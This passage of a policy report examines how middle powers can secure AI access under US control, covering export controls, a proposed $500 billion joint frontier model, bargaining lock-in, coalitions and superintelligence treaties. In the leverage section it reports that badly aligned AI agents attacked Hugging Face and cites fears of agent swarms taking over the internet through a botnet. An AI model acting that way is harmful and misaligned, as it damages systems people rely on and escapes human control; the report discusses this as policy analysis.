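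| Encryption in the 1990s | Free algorithms and foreign software | Only in part | The US dropped most limits in 2000 |
| Nuclear fuel | Few until the 1970s, several afterwards | Increasingly, from the 1970s | Safeguards outlasted the American market share |
| EUV machines for China | None so far | Yes; the Netherlands controls the only supplier | China has received none |
| AI chips for China | Smuggled, rented and domestic chips | Only in part | A wide gap in compute, a narrow one in models |

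The nuclear case suggests that common rules among suppliers can partly offset the influence a state loses when substitutes appear. A buyer who left the United States for France met similar conditions there. The Centre for European Reform thinks an agreement on common rules for chip-making equipment is more feasible than before, because European governments have become more united and more worried about China. For frontier models, China is the only other host state, so an agreement among American allies would do little to stop customers from switching.

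Unpredictable controls give people more reason to look for alternatives. An article in Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their level of access, when it may restrict that access and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common rules on cybersecurity, incident reporting and passing the technology on. Allies might accept strict conditions in such an agreement more readily than a mild rule that can change without warning.

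The United States has considerable room to be strict because frontier models have no equal substitute today, but that will last only until other models catch up. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that is still true, an order that kept a model from foreigners for 18 days withheld something they could not get elsewhere. After seven months, they could probably download a model about as good from a Chinese developer.

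## Should other countries build a frontier model, buy access or pool their strength?

A country without a frontier developer can try to build a model, buy access to a foreign one, or pool its resources with other countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), argues that the choice should depend on how fast the frontier advances and on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

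### Four scenarios

Combining the two variables gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Sensible strategy for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs, and use it to secure access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rebuild firms and public services quickly around widely available models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for the same access as the closest American allies |
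| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Compete on how well firms use AI |

The conditions and strategy for Chokepoint World come from the Carnegie analysis. The rest of the table is inferred from the scenarios' names and the two variables.

In Chokepoint World, more compute keeps producing much better models. Developers learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, American export controls hold, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. The US government then has the motive and the means to keep the best models from foreigners. The order to Anthropic in June was a preview of this. It came less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

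Winter-Levy and colleagues consider chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. This is plausible because chokepoints stay valuable when models become cheap, whereas a national model is worth little if a free one is just as good. If anyone can download an excellent model, more people will want chips to run it on, and ASML and TSMC will still sell the machines and manufacturing needed to make them.

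But few governments can acquire a chokepoint in time. The Carnegie analysis cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded, but success took decades. The countries that already hold chokepoints have mostly gained lower tariffs and export exemptions from them, not guaranteed access to models. Where the right choice is unclear, the analysis advises governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes.

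Progress looks fast at present. The size of the premium is harder to judge, because most estimates measure it in months, and the same lag can mean a larger premium when progress is faster. Chinese models, for example, lag by about seven months on average. If the best models gain 10 points a year on some test, a follower seven months behind scores about 6 points lower. If they gain 30 points a year, the same follower scores 17.5 points lower.

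The value of having the newest model also depends on the task. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters may gain nothing from it, while an agency looking for software flaws before attackers find them may need it badly. A country therefore needn't choose the same strategy for routine administration and cyber defence.

### Can a latecomer catch up?

South Korea's steel industry is a hopeful precedent for countries that want to build their own models. *Against Comparative Advantage* recalls that the steelmaker POSCO succeeded against expectations. In 1981 the World Bank called it the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its production costs were two-thirds lower than those of US Steel. The essay argues that people dismiss today's national AI projects in Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia much as they once dismissed POSCO.

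The comparison is imperfect, because Japanese steelmakers sold POSCO much of the technology it needed and helped it build its plant, whereas frontier developers guard their methods. Steel also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up by making a familiar product more cheaply. In AI, a newcomer that sets out to match this year's best model may be a year behind by the time it finishes.

Developers outside the two host states have built useful models with much less computing power. France's Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Canada's Cohere has focused on models that businesses can run cheaply on their own machines, and its Command A needs only two AI chips. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025 and published its training data and methods as well as its parameters. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was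 trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, six times the product of those two numbers approximates the computing operations used in training. The result is about 6 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

These are real achievements, particularly for customers who care about privacy, cost or local languages, but they don't give a government a substitute for the best American models in tasks where the premium is large. Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that Mistral and Cohere have not come close to the frontier, and that top researchers no longer believe they will.

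### Leicht's $500 billion plan

In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures could be far off and is confident only of the order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Rented and repurposed compute until those are ready | $25 billion |
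| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying teams and technology from existing national developers | $25 billion |
| Use of foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The $3 billion he allows for electricity looks too low if it has to cover four years. His data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts. At 5.5 gigawatts, they would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, costing $2.9 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. But even an error of several billion dollars would hardly affect the total.

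The plan costs about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend in 2026. Leicht's likely founding members, the EU, Canada and Australia, could afford it, since it is roughly 0.5% of their combined GDP. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for their security.

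Governments would pay for most of the project but would not run it. Leicht wants it structured like a private company, because no other kind of organisation has produced a frontier model. About seven founders would lead it, each with a guaranteed package worth hundreds of millions of dollars, followed by some 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff. Many would have to come from American developers, since they would bring knowledge of unpublished methods. Each member government would appoint a senior official, with an expert team, to handle relations with the company and keep ministries out of its technical work. The governments would own shares they could later sell.

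Leicht compares this arrangement to Airbus, which European governments backed from 1970. The comparison is encouraging about ownership but less so about speed, because Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, while Leicht hopes the joint developer could release a frontier model about two years after its launch.

American opposition is the hardest problem. The project would need chips from Nvidia and, at first, coding agents from American developers, and Washington could withhold both. It could also retaliate over trade or intelligence sharing. Leicht proposes what he calls a coercion shield, in which coalition members would restrict lithography machines and other supplies that American companies need if the United States blocked the chips. Nvidia would suffer too, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Allowing a profitable trade to continue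 would be a smaller concession for Washington than changing American models. But Leicht admits that the shield would use up most of the coalition's leverage on a single risky project.

He also expects that the project won't happen. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he said that probably no treasury would happily buy its share of a speculative enterprise that has no clear customers and that Washington could sabotage. Voters might turn against AI before the project produced anything. Every six months of delay also adds about $100 billion to the price, so by his reckoning it had reached about $600 billion by December.

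### Is a cheaper attempt worthless?

Leicht rejects smaller projects as a response to an American cut-off. He argues that if Washington blocks access to the best models, having a model some months behind won't make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, importing the best ones is cheaper than building one. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

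That warning seems fair, because the only cut-off so far, which lasted 18 days and affected two models, fits neither of Leicht's cases. A government with a decent alternative could have kept essential services running until access returned, even if the alternative was weaker than Mythos. Leicht himself suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback. His argument is strongest against governments that describe a fallback as a future frontier model and then make their own firms and civil servants use it.

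The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a middle course in which countries pool specialised data and share the cost of pretraining, then concentrate on areas where they don't need to match American scale. It suggests reliability as one such area, since industries such as medicine and aviation will want proof that an AI system works before they depend on it. Members would get something useful even if they never reached the frontier, which makes the plan easier to justify to a finance ministry than Leicht's all-or-nothing project. The plan would not protect them in Chokepoint World if the abilities they needed came only with scale.

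### The case for importing American AI

Leicht and Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers should stop racing to build frontier AI and compete at using it. They see an advantage for countries that have working institutions and industries to improve and don't have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars training models.

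The strategy's proponents acknowledge that it leaves hard problems. Governments need arrangements that guarantee access, public services that can change, and a valuable place in the AI economy. They also need to keep enough tax revenue. Even a country that uses American AI very well could struggle to pay its pensions, because AI may move income from local workers to shareholders in the countries that build it.

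Leicht separates three dangers for importers, which call for different remedies. A supplier may raise its prices, and importers can guard against this by designing systems that can switch models. Supply may run short when developers want their chips for training or for customers at home. Countries can't stockpile AI services like oil, but they can buy from data centres in several places and keep some of their own. Finally, the exporter may cut the country off. Leicht doesn't think importers can eliminate this danger at a reasonable cost, so he would protect only the essentials, with secure domestic systems for national security and a fallback model held by a trusted ally.

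Forethought, a research group, argues that heavy use of a model by itself gives a country some protection, because the company selling it would lose more revenue if its government cut that country off. The company therefore has a stronger reason to lobby against such an order. But heavy use also makes the country more dependent on the model. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals around a model would probably suffer from a cutoff sooner than the company would.

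American developers may also ration access without being ordered to. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons: competitors can distil their models, criminals can misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. These are also reasons to favour some customers over others, so an importer would have to compete with American firms for access and could be given lower priority even if no one meant to punish it.

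### Caffarra's reply

Leicht has also proposed tying European industry more closely to American developers. According to the economist Cristina Caffarra, his essay "Alliance Engine" proposes that American companies supply the models and European manufacturers supply the factories, data and technical knowledge. The data would stay in Europe, and both sides would share the profits. Europe would have something American developers want, because a new material or machine designed by an AI system still has to be manufactured.

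*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that this plan would lead to further capture. The economic argument, developed in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), is that the side with more bargaining power gets the larger share of the profits. Bargaining power depends on outside options, meaning what each side could do without the other. Once a factory has built its work around one model, it can't easily leave, and its original contract won't protect it because long-term contracts are almost never enforceable as circumstances change.

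A textbook model of bargaining shows how this works. In a made-up example, a manufacturer and a developer can earn 100 together. Each receives what it could earn alone, plus half of the remainder.

| | Before integration | After integration |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's earnings without the developer | 40 | 5 |
| Developer's earnings without the manufacturer | 10 | 10 |
| Remaining gain to split | 50 | 85 |
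| Manufacturer receives | 65 | 47.5 |
| Developer receives | 35 | 52.5 |

The manufacturer expects 65 when it signs the contract. When it renegotiates with the developer some years later, it gets only 47.5, although the partnership is as productive as before. It still earns more than the 40 it could have made alone, so Caffarra's argument doesn't by itself show that integration is a mistake. But if the developer could take 70% of the remaining gain, the manufacturer would end up with 30.5 and would have done better to refuse.

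She points to Europe's experience with American platforms. European companies built businesses on search engines and app stores, expecting fair terms because an app store needs apps. But there were two big app stores and about two million apps, so the stores could set the terms. Leicht could answer that Europe has only a few makers of products such as advanced machine tools, and that AI developers cannot replace them as easily as an app store can replace an app. That seems right for ASML or Zeiss, but much less so for an ordinary parts supplier.

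Much of this dispute is about facts. Caffarra says open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap with American ones and that Europeans increasingly use them. Leicht thinks they are usually a generation behind. Tests in real factories could show whether the difference matters there. Switching costs can also be measured, and law can reduce them. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch, though a manufacturer would still have to pay to rebuild its own systems and retrain its staff.

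They also disagree about values. Leicht would accept considerable dependence if it made Europe richer and gave the United States a reason to look after its allies. Caffarra sees control by foreign companies as a harm in itself and would presumably give up some income to avoid it. Measuring the frontier premium cannot settle how much independence is worth. On the facts, Caffarra is more convincing about what happens after a factory locks itself in, and Leicht is more convincing about what a factory loses by refusing the best tools. A manufacturer can address both concerns by using an American model while keeping its data in a form that another model can use and regularly testing a replacement.

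### Specialise, align or stay between the powers

Some countries have options besides building a frontier model or buying access to one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, pooling resources with other middle powers, and hedging between suppliers.

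Specialising suits countries that already have a strong industry, but it loses its value if customers find another supplier. Aligning with a superpower is quicker, and Chatham House notes that it gives a country advanced technology without the cost of developing it. Chatham House considers this rational for states that face acute security threats or have little technical capacity. But the superpower's priorities can change, and the weaker country may have to accept standards and rules it dislikes. Even close American allies such as Japan and South Korea lost access in June.

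Some countries instead try to benefit from their position between the United States and China, as the brokers in Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* do. A broker might, for example, host American data centres, use Chinese open-weight models and discuss standards with both governments.

This works only while both powers tolerate it. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips. The announcement drew attention in Washington, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Washington showed its suspicion again in November 2026, when it included Malaysia in its stricter chip licensing. The connections that make a broker useful can also make it look untrustworthy, and the risk grows as the rivalry intensifies.

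### Open-weight models as a hedge

Woodward and Rogoyski favour drawing on several sources of AI. A country might use American frontier models where they are much better than the alternatives, run open-weight models on its own machines for services it cannot do without, and have its own testers check both. This costs more than buying everything from one supplier, but far less than training a frontier model.

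An open-weight model is a good fallback because nobody can switch it off. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 with a trillion parameters, takes up about 600 gigabytes in compressed form and fits on one server with eight large AI chips, so a ministry could keep a copy on its own premises. Running it for a whole civil service would take many such servers, and engineers who had practised moving work onto them. A country that has downloaded a model but never used it has a much weaker fallback than it may think.

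Open-weight models are still several months behind closed ones, as the AI Security Institute's cyber tests showed. That delay is tolerable for most office work but worse for cyber defence, because attackers can download the same models and some will have better ones.

The hedge could also weaken with time. Copies already downloaded will keep working, but Leicht warns that Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models once foreigners depend on them. These developers may also fall further behind if American developers prevent distillation or keep their strongest models for internal use. These changes would tend to happen together in Chokepoint World, where countries would most need a fallback. Several countries could reduce the risk by jointly funding their own open-weight developer, which would be worth having even if it didn't reach the frontier.

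### Pooling public contracts

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. One of its proposals is reciprocal public procurement, in which governments open their public contracts to one another's suppliers. Canada's Cohere could then compete for work in German ministries, and France's Mistral for work in Canadian ones. Both companies would gain a larger market over which to spread the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people use it.

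Governments that buy jointly could also get better terms from American developers. If twenty governments each spent $500 million a year and negotiated together, they would provide about 15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. They could ask for long notice before any withdrawal of access, or for copies of models on their own premises, though no contract would override an order from the US government.

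RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* notes that Canada became the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, a similar €150 billion programme for buying arms jointly. Britain also tried to join, but the talks failed in November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on how much Britain should pay. An AI scheme would face the same argument about money. It would also have to respect the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, under which the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan promised to treat American suppliers equally in many public contracts. If the scheme protected weak suppliers, ministries might end up with worse software.

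### What middle powers have done together

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave this kind of cooperation a slogan at Davos in January 2026, when he called for "building coalitions that work" issue by issue, as quoted in Hague (2026). In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced plans to work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she also said this should not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States.

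Most of the activity since then has been talk. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observed that more middle powers were realising they needed to cooperate, and urged Britain to help. The same month, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts called on Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their Montreal summit. Tapscott supported the idea in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) and wanted the charter to centre on technological sovereignty and AI governance. The most useful practical cooperation is probably still the national AI institutes' shared testing software and joint exercises.

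*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for small groups of countries with complementary strengths rather than a large alliance. A few governments that need one another's chips, energy or testers can agree faster, and each has a clearer reason to stay. But a small group is easier for a superpower to pressure.

### Why members might leave

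A coalition that wants something from Washington has to survive offers to its individual members. Imagine six governments that jointly ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, and suppose their pressure works only if at least five of them stay together. If it works, each remaining member gains 6. If it fails, each gains 2. Washington offers any member that leaves a private deal worth 7. (The numbers are invented.)

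Each government is tempted to leave, because it would get 7 instead of 6 and the coalition can survive one departure. If two leave, the coalition fails and the remaining four get only 2 each, so a government that expects others to leave has a strong reason to leave first. Washington has to give up only 14 to win over two members, much less than the 36 needed to satisfy all six.

Members could discourage departures by each paying a deposit that they would lose if they left. With a deposit worth 2, a private deal would be worth only 5, less than the 6 available from a successful coalition. But a member that expected the coalition to fail would still leave, since 5 is more than the 2 it would get by staying. The deposit would have to exceed 5 to keep members from leaving in a panic. Leicht's plan includes a large deposit of this kind, because governments would commit most of their money at the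 start and forfeit it if they withdrew.

Real governments also weigh their security and their other exports, so Washington has many things to offer them. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States, and President Trump broke those talks off four months later. A bilateral deal can turn out badly even for the country that gets it. Governments that remember this may be more willing to stay in a coalition, though Britain, Japan and South Korea have kept signing American declarations while discussing alternatives.

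It is sensible for most countries to start by buying access and maintaining a tested fallback. Pooling contracts and testing would strengthen this approach at low cost, and a government can do both without deciding which of the four scenarios it believes. A joint frontier model makes sense only if the premium becomes very large, the United States proves persistently unreliable, and enough governments commit before the price becomes unaffordable. Those conditions are unlikely to all be met, but preparing the legal and financial plans would cost little compared with starting from nothing in a crisis.

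### The Netherlands and Brazil

The same analysis leads to different advice for the Netherlands and Brazil. The Netherlands already has one of the industry's strongest chokepoints in ASML. In Chokepoint World, its best plan is to keep that position, agree on export policy with its EU partners so that nobody can isolate it, and ask for assured access to models as part of any agreement on China. If the premium shrinks, ASML keeps its value and Dutch firms can use cheap models.

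A Dutch frontier model would add little to this. The Netherlands has a public language-model project, GPT-NL, which began with €13.5 million. That is enough for research and for a model that handles Dutch well under Dutch law, but it would buy only a few hundred of the three million chips in Leicht's plan.

Brazil has more than ten times as many people but no comparable hold on the supply chain. Its national AI plan for 2024–2028 provides 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, less than 1% of Leicht's estimate. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. A Brazilian government therefore has to consider that an unrelated dispute with the United States could affect its access to AI.

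Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes how a Latin American country that uses a foreign company's AI to manage its power grid, ports and soy exports could lose updates or services in a diplomatic dispute. Brazil should therefore worry less about owning the best model than about which systems it connects to a foreign one. It could run its ports and grid on open-weight models in domestic data centres, and buy American models for work where an interruption would do little harm. Its large market and plentiful renewable electricity could help it attract several suppliers, although the American licence requirement for advanced chips will delay any data centres it builds.

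If open-weight models keep up, this could serve Brazil very well, because it would get most of the benefit of frontier AI without paying for its development. In Chokepoint World it would be badly exposed. Pooling with neighbours would then help with costs but give Brazil little that Washington needs. Rare earths are probably its best candidate for future leverage, since it has some of the world's largest reserves, though it produces very little. Refineries would take years to build, so Brazil would have to start before it knew whether it needed them.

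## Should leverage be used to make AI development safer or to serve national interests?

The strategies suggested for the Netherlands and Brazil would secure those countries' access to AI. A government with leverage could instead ask American developers to make their models safer, which would protect people in every country. It may have to choose between these goals, because each concession it wins from Washington makes the next harder to win. Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should put their own interests first, and that people who work on AI safety have often given them bad advice.

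### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) criticises the AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, campaigners and funders most concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its members have promoted safety rules in Europe, lobbied governments to influence Washington and sought signatories for a treaty. Leicht argues that each time they hoped to use middle powers as leverage over American AI development.

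Leicht starts from the premise that attempts to use influence over AI development to make it safer have achieved little. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice an effective tool, but expects that if any rule became a real burden, the developer would get the US government to help it escape. He has even less hope for the UN. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Leicht suspected that most powerful decision-makers on AI had never heard of the call. With less than a month left, no such agreement appears close.

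He also expects outside influence to weaken because AI is no longer obscure, and obscurity once helped European technology rules spread. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

Leicht's third premise is that attempts to constrain the United States through foreign laws and treaties do harm. American safety advocates often have to deny that they want to import European rules. Leicht argues that safety organisations made such treaties harder to get by announcing that they would use them to constrain the United States.

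Finally, he thinks pressing for safety uses up leverage that a country needs for itself. A government short of money and allies will be suspicious of advisers who want it to make sacrifices for the whole world. He complains that many safety organisations hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. He thinks the sound objection was that they might be a bad investment.

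Leicht concludes that middle powers should prepare for AI's effects by building defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and by planning for the loss of income and tax revenue to American companies. He worries in particular about growth rates. If one economy grows at 5% a year and another at 2%, the ratio of their sizes doubles in about 24 years. If the faster one grows at 12%, it doubles in about seven. He thinks a country that becomes strong by pursuing its own interests might one day influence AI development.

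The record since January partly supports Leicht's argument. The European Commission has used its new powers to ask questions but apparently not to impose a fine. It has had those powers only since August, though, so there is little evidence so far. Leicht's essay concentrates on laws and treaties, but the best evidence against it comes from testing. British government testers got OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safeguards without provoking a backlash or using up any leverage. It is harder to judge whether any association with Europe has harmed American safety advocates. Members of Congress have since proposed letting the government block dangerous models, so strict rules are still under consideration, but nobody knows what Congress would have proposed without that association.

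### Is safety elsewhere a national interest?

One reply is that Leicht draws the line between national and global interests in the wrong place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty argues that superintelligence would threaten the national security of "every state on Earth" wherever it was built. On that view, a Dutch minister who presses for safer development in California is protecting Dutch citizens.

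Leicht acknowledges the argument in a footnote but says nobody has got very far in persuading governments of it. That may be changing, since the heads of AI companies now give similar warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns about AI agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

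A country can prepare for a temporary attack by fixing software flaws, keeping backups and practising how to run hospitals offline. These measures would do little against a model that nobody could stop, so the people who worry most about loss of control want safety measures during development. Leicht can answer that a country doesn't gain influence over development just because it needs it.

The best use of leverage depends heavily on the odds of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country can use its leverage to ask for guaranteed access to models, which would be worth $2 billion to it. If the request has a 40% chance of success, the expected gain is $800 million. The country could instead ask for a safety measure that would lower the risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If that request has a 5% chance of success and the disaster would cost the country $500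 billion, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $25 million. A government that considers only its own gain should ask for access. But if 40 similar countries would share the protection, their combined expected gain from the safety request is $1 billion, more than the $800 million one country expects from asking for access. A safety measure can therefore benefit every country without justifying the use of any single country's leverage, unless several countries share the burden or the chance of success is much higher.

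Some useful work serves both safety and national interests. Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, thinks Leicht is largely right but says that the two cannot be separated there. A Nigerian official who understands how AI systems fail can protect Nigerians better and is also more likely to contribute something useful at international negotiations. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but can build the mechanisms that such treaties would need, such as incident reporting. Most middle powers also have a lot of work to do on their own rules. Their prohibitions cover what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so the authorities usually have to wait until someone causes harm before they can act.

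A country can also have selfish reasons to care how a model is trained. Forethought wants middle powers to ensure that any American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This demand concerns AI development, which Leicht thinks middle powers can't influence, but it serves their national interest as narrowly as any trade deal.

Some funders are supporting work that goes against Leicht's conclusion. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work that includes building leverage, using it to make AI safer and helping the great powers coordinate. Applications closed on 23 October, so there are no results yet.

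### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Leicht calls their proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to control development from outside. The groups' earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that this is urgent because once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Everyone else would then depend on that country's goodwill.

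Their treaty would work in stages:

1. Governments sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
2. Members accept inspections and other checks to prove that none of them is building superintelligence.
3. They stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and stop buying AI services from them.
4. If an outsider crosses an agreed line in AI research, all members impose penalties they have fixed in advance. These rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.
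5. As more countries join, staying out becomes more costly, until one superpower prefers to join and its rival has to follow.

The population condition is harder to meet at the start. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce more than 20% of world GDP but have only about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

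Leicht objects that the plan gives members no way to back out and great rewards for defecting. Washington could offer each member a private deal, as in the earlier example of six governments. One co-author of the proposal has conceded the point and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. But the remaining members would have to impose those penalties and accept some harm to themselves, and they would be least able to do so when many were leaving at once.

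Timing is just as serious a problem. Export bans would slow the construction of new data centres, but the chips already installed would keep working, so a superpower that thought it was a year from superintelligence might decide to endure the sanctions. According to the proposal, even total isolation might fail at that point. The self-defence clause would then set the members against nuclear-armed states, which could cause a catastrophe of its own.

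MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), avoids that confrontation by having the United States and China lead the coalition and serve as the initial members of its Executive Council. Other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later, a criterion that would give the Netherlands a claim to a seat but probably not Nigeria. This approach doesn't require coercing Washington or Beijing, but it can't begin until both want it.

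### Has Washington made room for anyone else?

In January Leicht thought it inconceivable that Washington would let foreign governments decide its AI policy. Since then, pressure for slower development has come from inside American companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

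Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter at the time of the count, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said separately that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

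Fortune (2026) found the letter careful and slightly vague. It is unclear from the letter who would take part in the international effort. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Dean Ball, who wrote *The Race Worth Winning* with Leicht and now works at OpenAI, signed the letter. He commented that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

Amodei's September plan gave other governments a larger role. He wanted developers to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to coordinate with government support, and "the US and other democratic governments" to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. His summary of the last step two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described the United States pursuing coordination with China and didn't mention other democracies. He also praised the White House for setting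 up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

| Step in 2026 | Who takes part | Role for other governments |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | US government and an unspecified "international effort" | Possible, but undefined |
| Amodei's plan (September) | Developers, democracies, then authoritarian states | Coordination on standards and pace |
| White House Accord (September) | President Trump and six companies | None |
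| Incident hotline (September) | United States and China | None |
| Three proposals in Congress (by December) | A federal regulator and developers | None apparent |

Leicht's premise has therefore held up for middle powers. Washington does talk to another government about AI safety, but that government also hosts frontier developers, and even those talks have produced little. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman observed that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He still found the meeting chilling, because smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers.

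Other countries' best opportunity is probably to build the tools the letter's signatories asked for. If the United States and China ever agree to slow down, each will want proof that the other has done so, and neither will readily trust the other's inspectors. Astralis suggests that middle powers could supply independent evaluators and neutral parties to verify an agreement.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent, because Sweden had no power to make anyone stop testing but helped remove the excuse that a ban couldn't be verified. In 1976, a group of scientific experts that Sweden had proposed began work in Geneva on how a worldwide network of seismometers could detect underground tests, although neither superpower was ready to stop testing. When governments negotiated a complete ban in the 1990s, they based much of its monitoring system on the group's work. The treaty still hasn't entered into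 force, but the network is operating.

Verifying AI development may be harder than detecting nuclear tests, since software produces no seismic signal, and there may not be twenty years to prepare. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. Britain's testers and G20 presidency give it an early chance to try. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain should use the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and acknowledges that this requires the support of the United States and China.

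### Countries without leverage

Most countries have no chokepoint, no large market and no testing institute. Leicht's advice to pursue the national interest assumes that others have some reason to listen to the government pursuing it. Oladimeji points out that Nigeria, with about 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry, has almost no representation where governments and companies make decisions about AI. He thinks Nigeria first has to join the discussion before others settle the rules.

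The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows how this happens. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues found that five were Latin American, the others were rich OECD members, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee in 2025, after it had finished the text.

African authors disagree about what their countries should ask for. Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance, quoted in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), says that Africa's perspective has been "vitally missing", probably because developers don't build their models with Africa in mind. Weak cyber defences leave many African countries more exposed when a model is misused, which gives them a reason to care about how safely models are developed.

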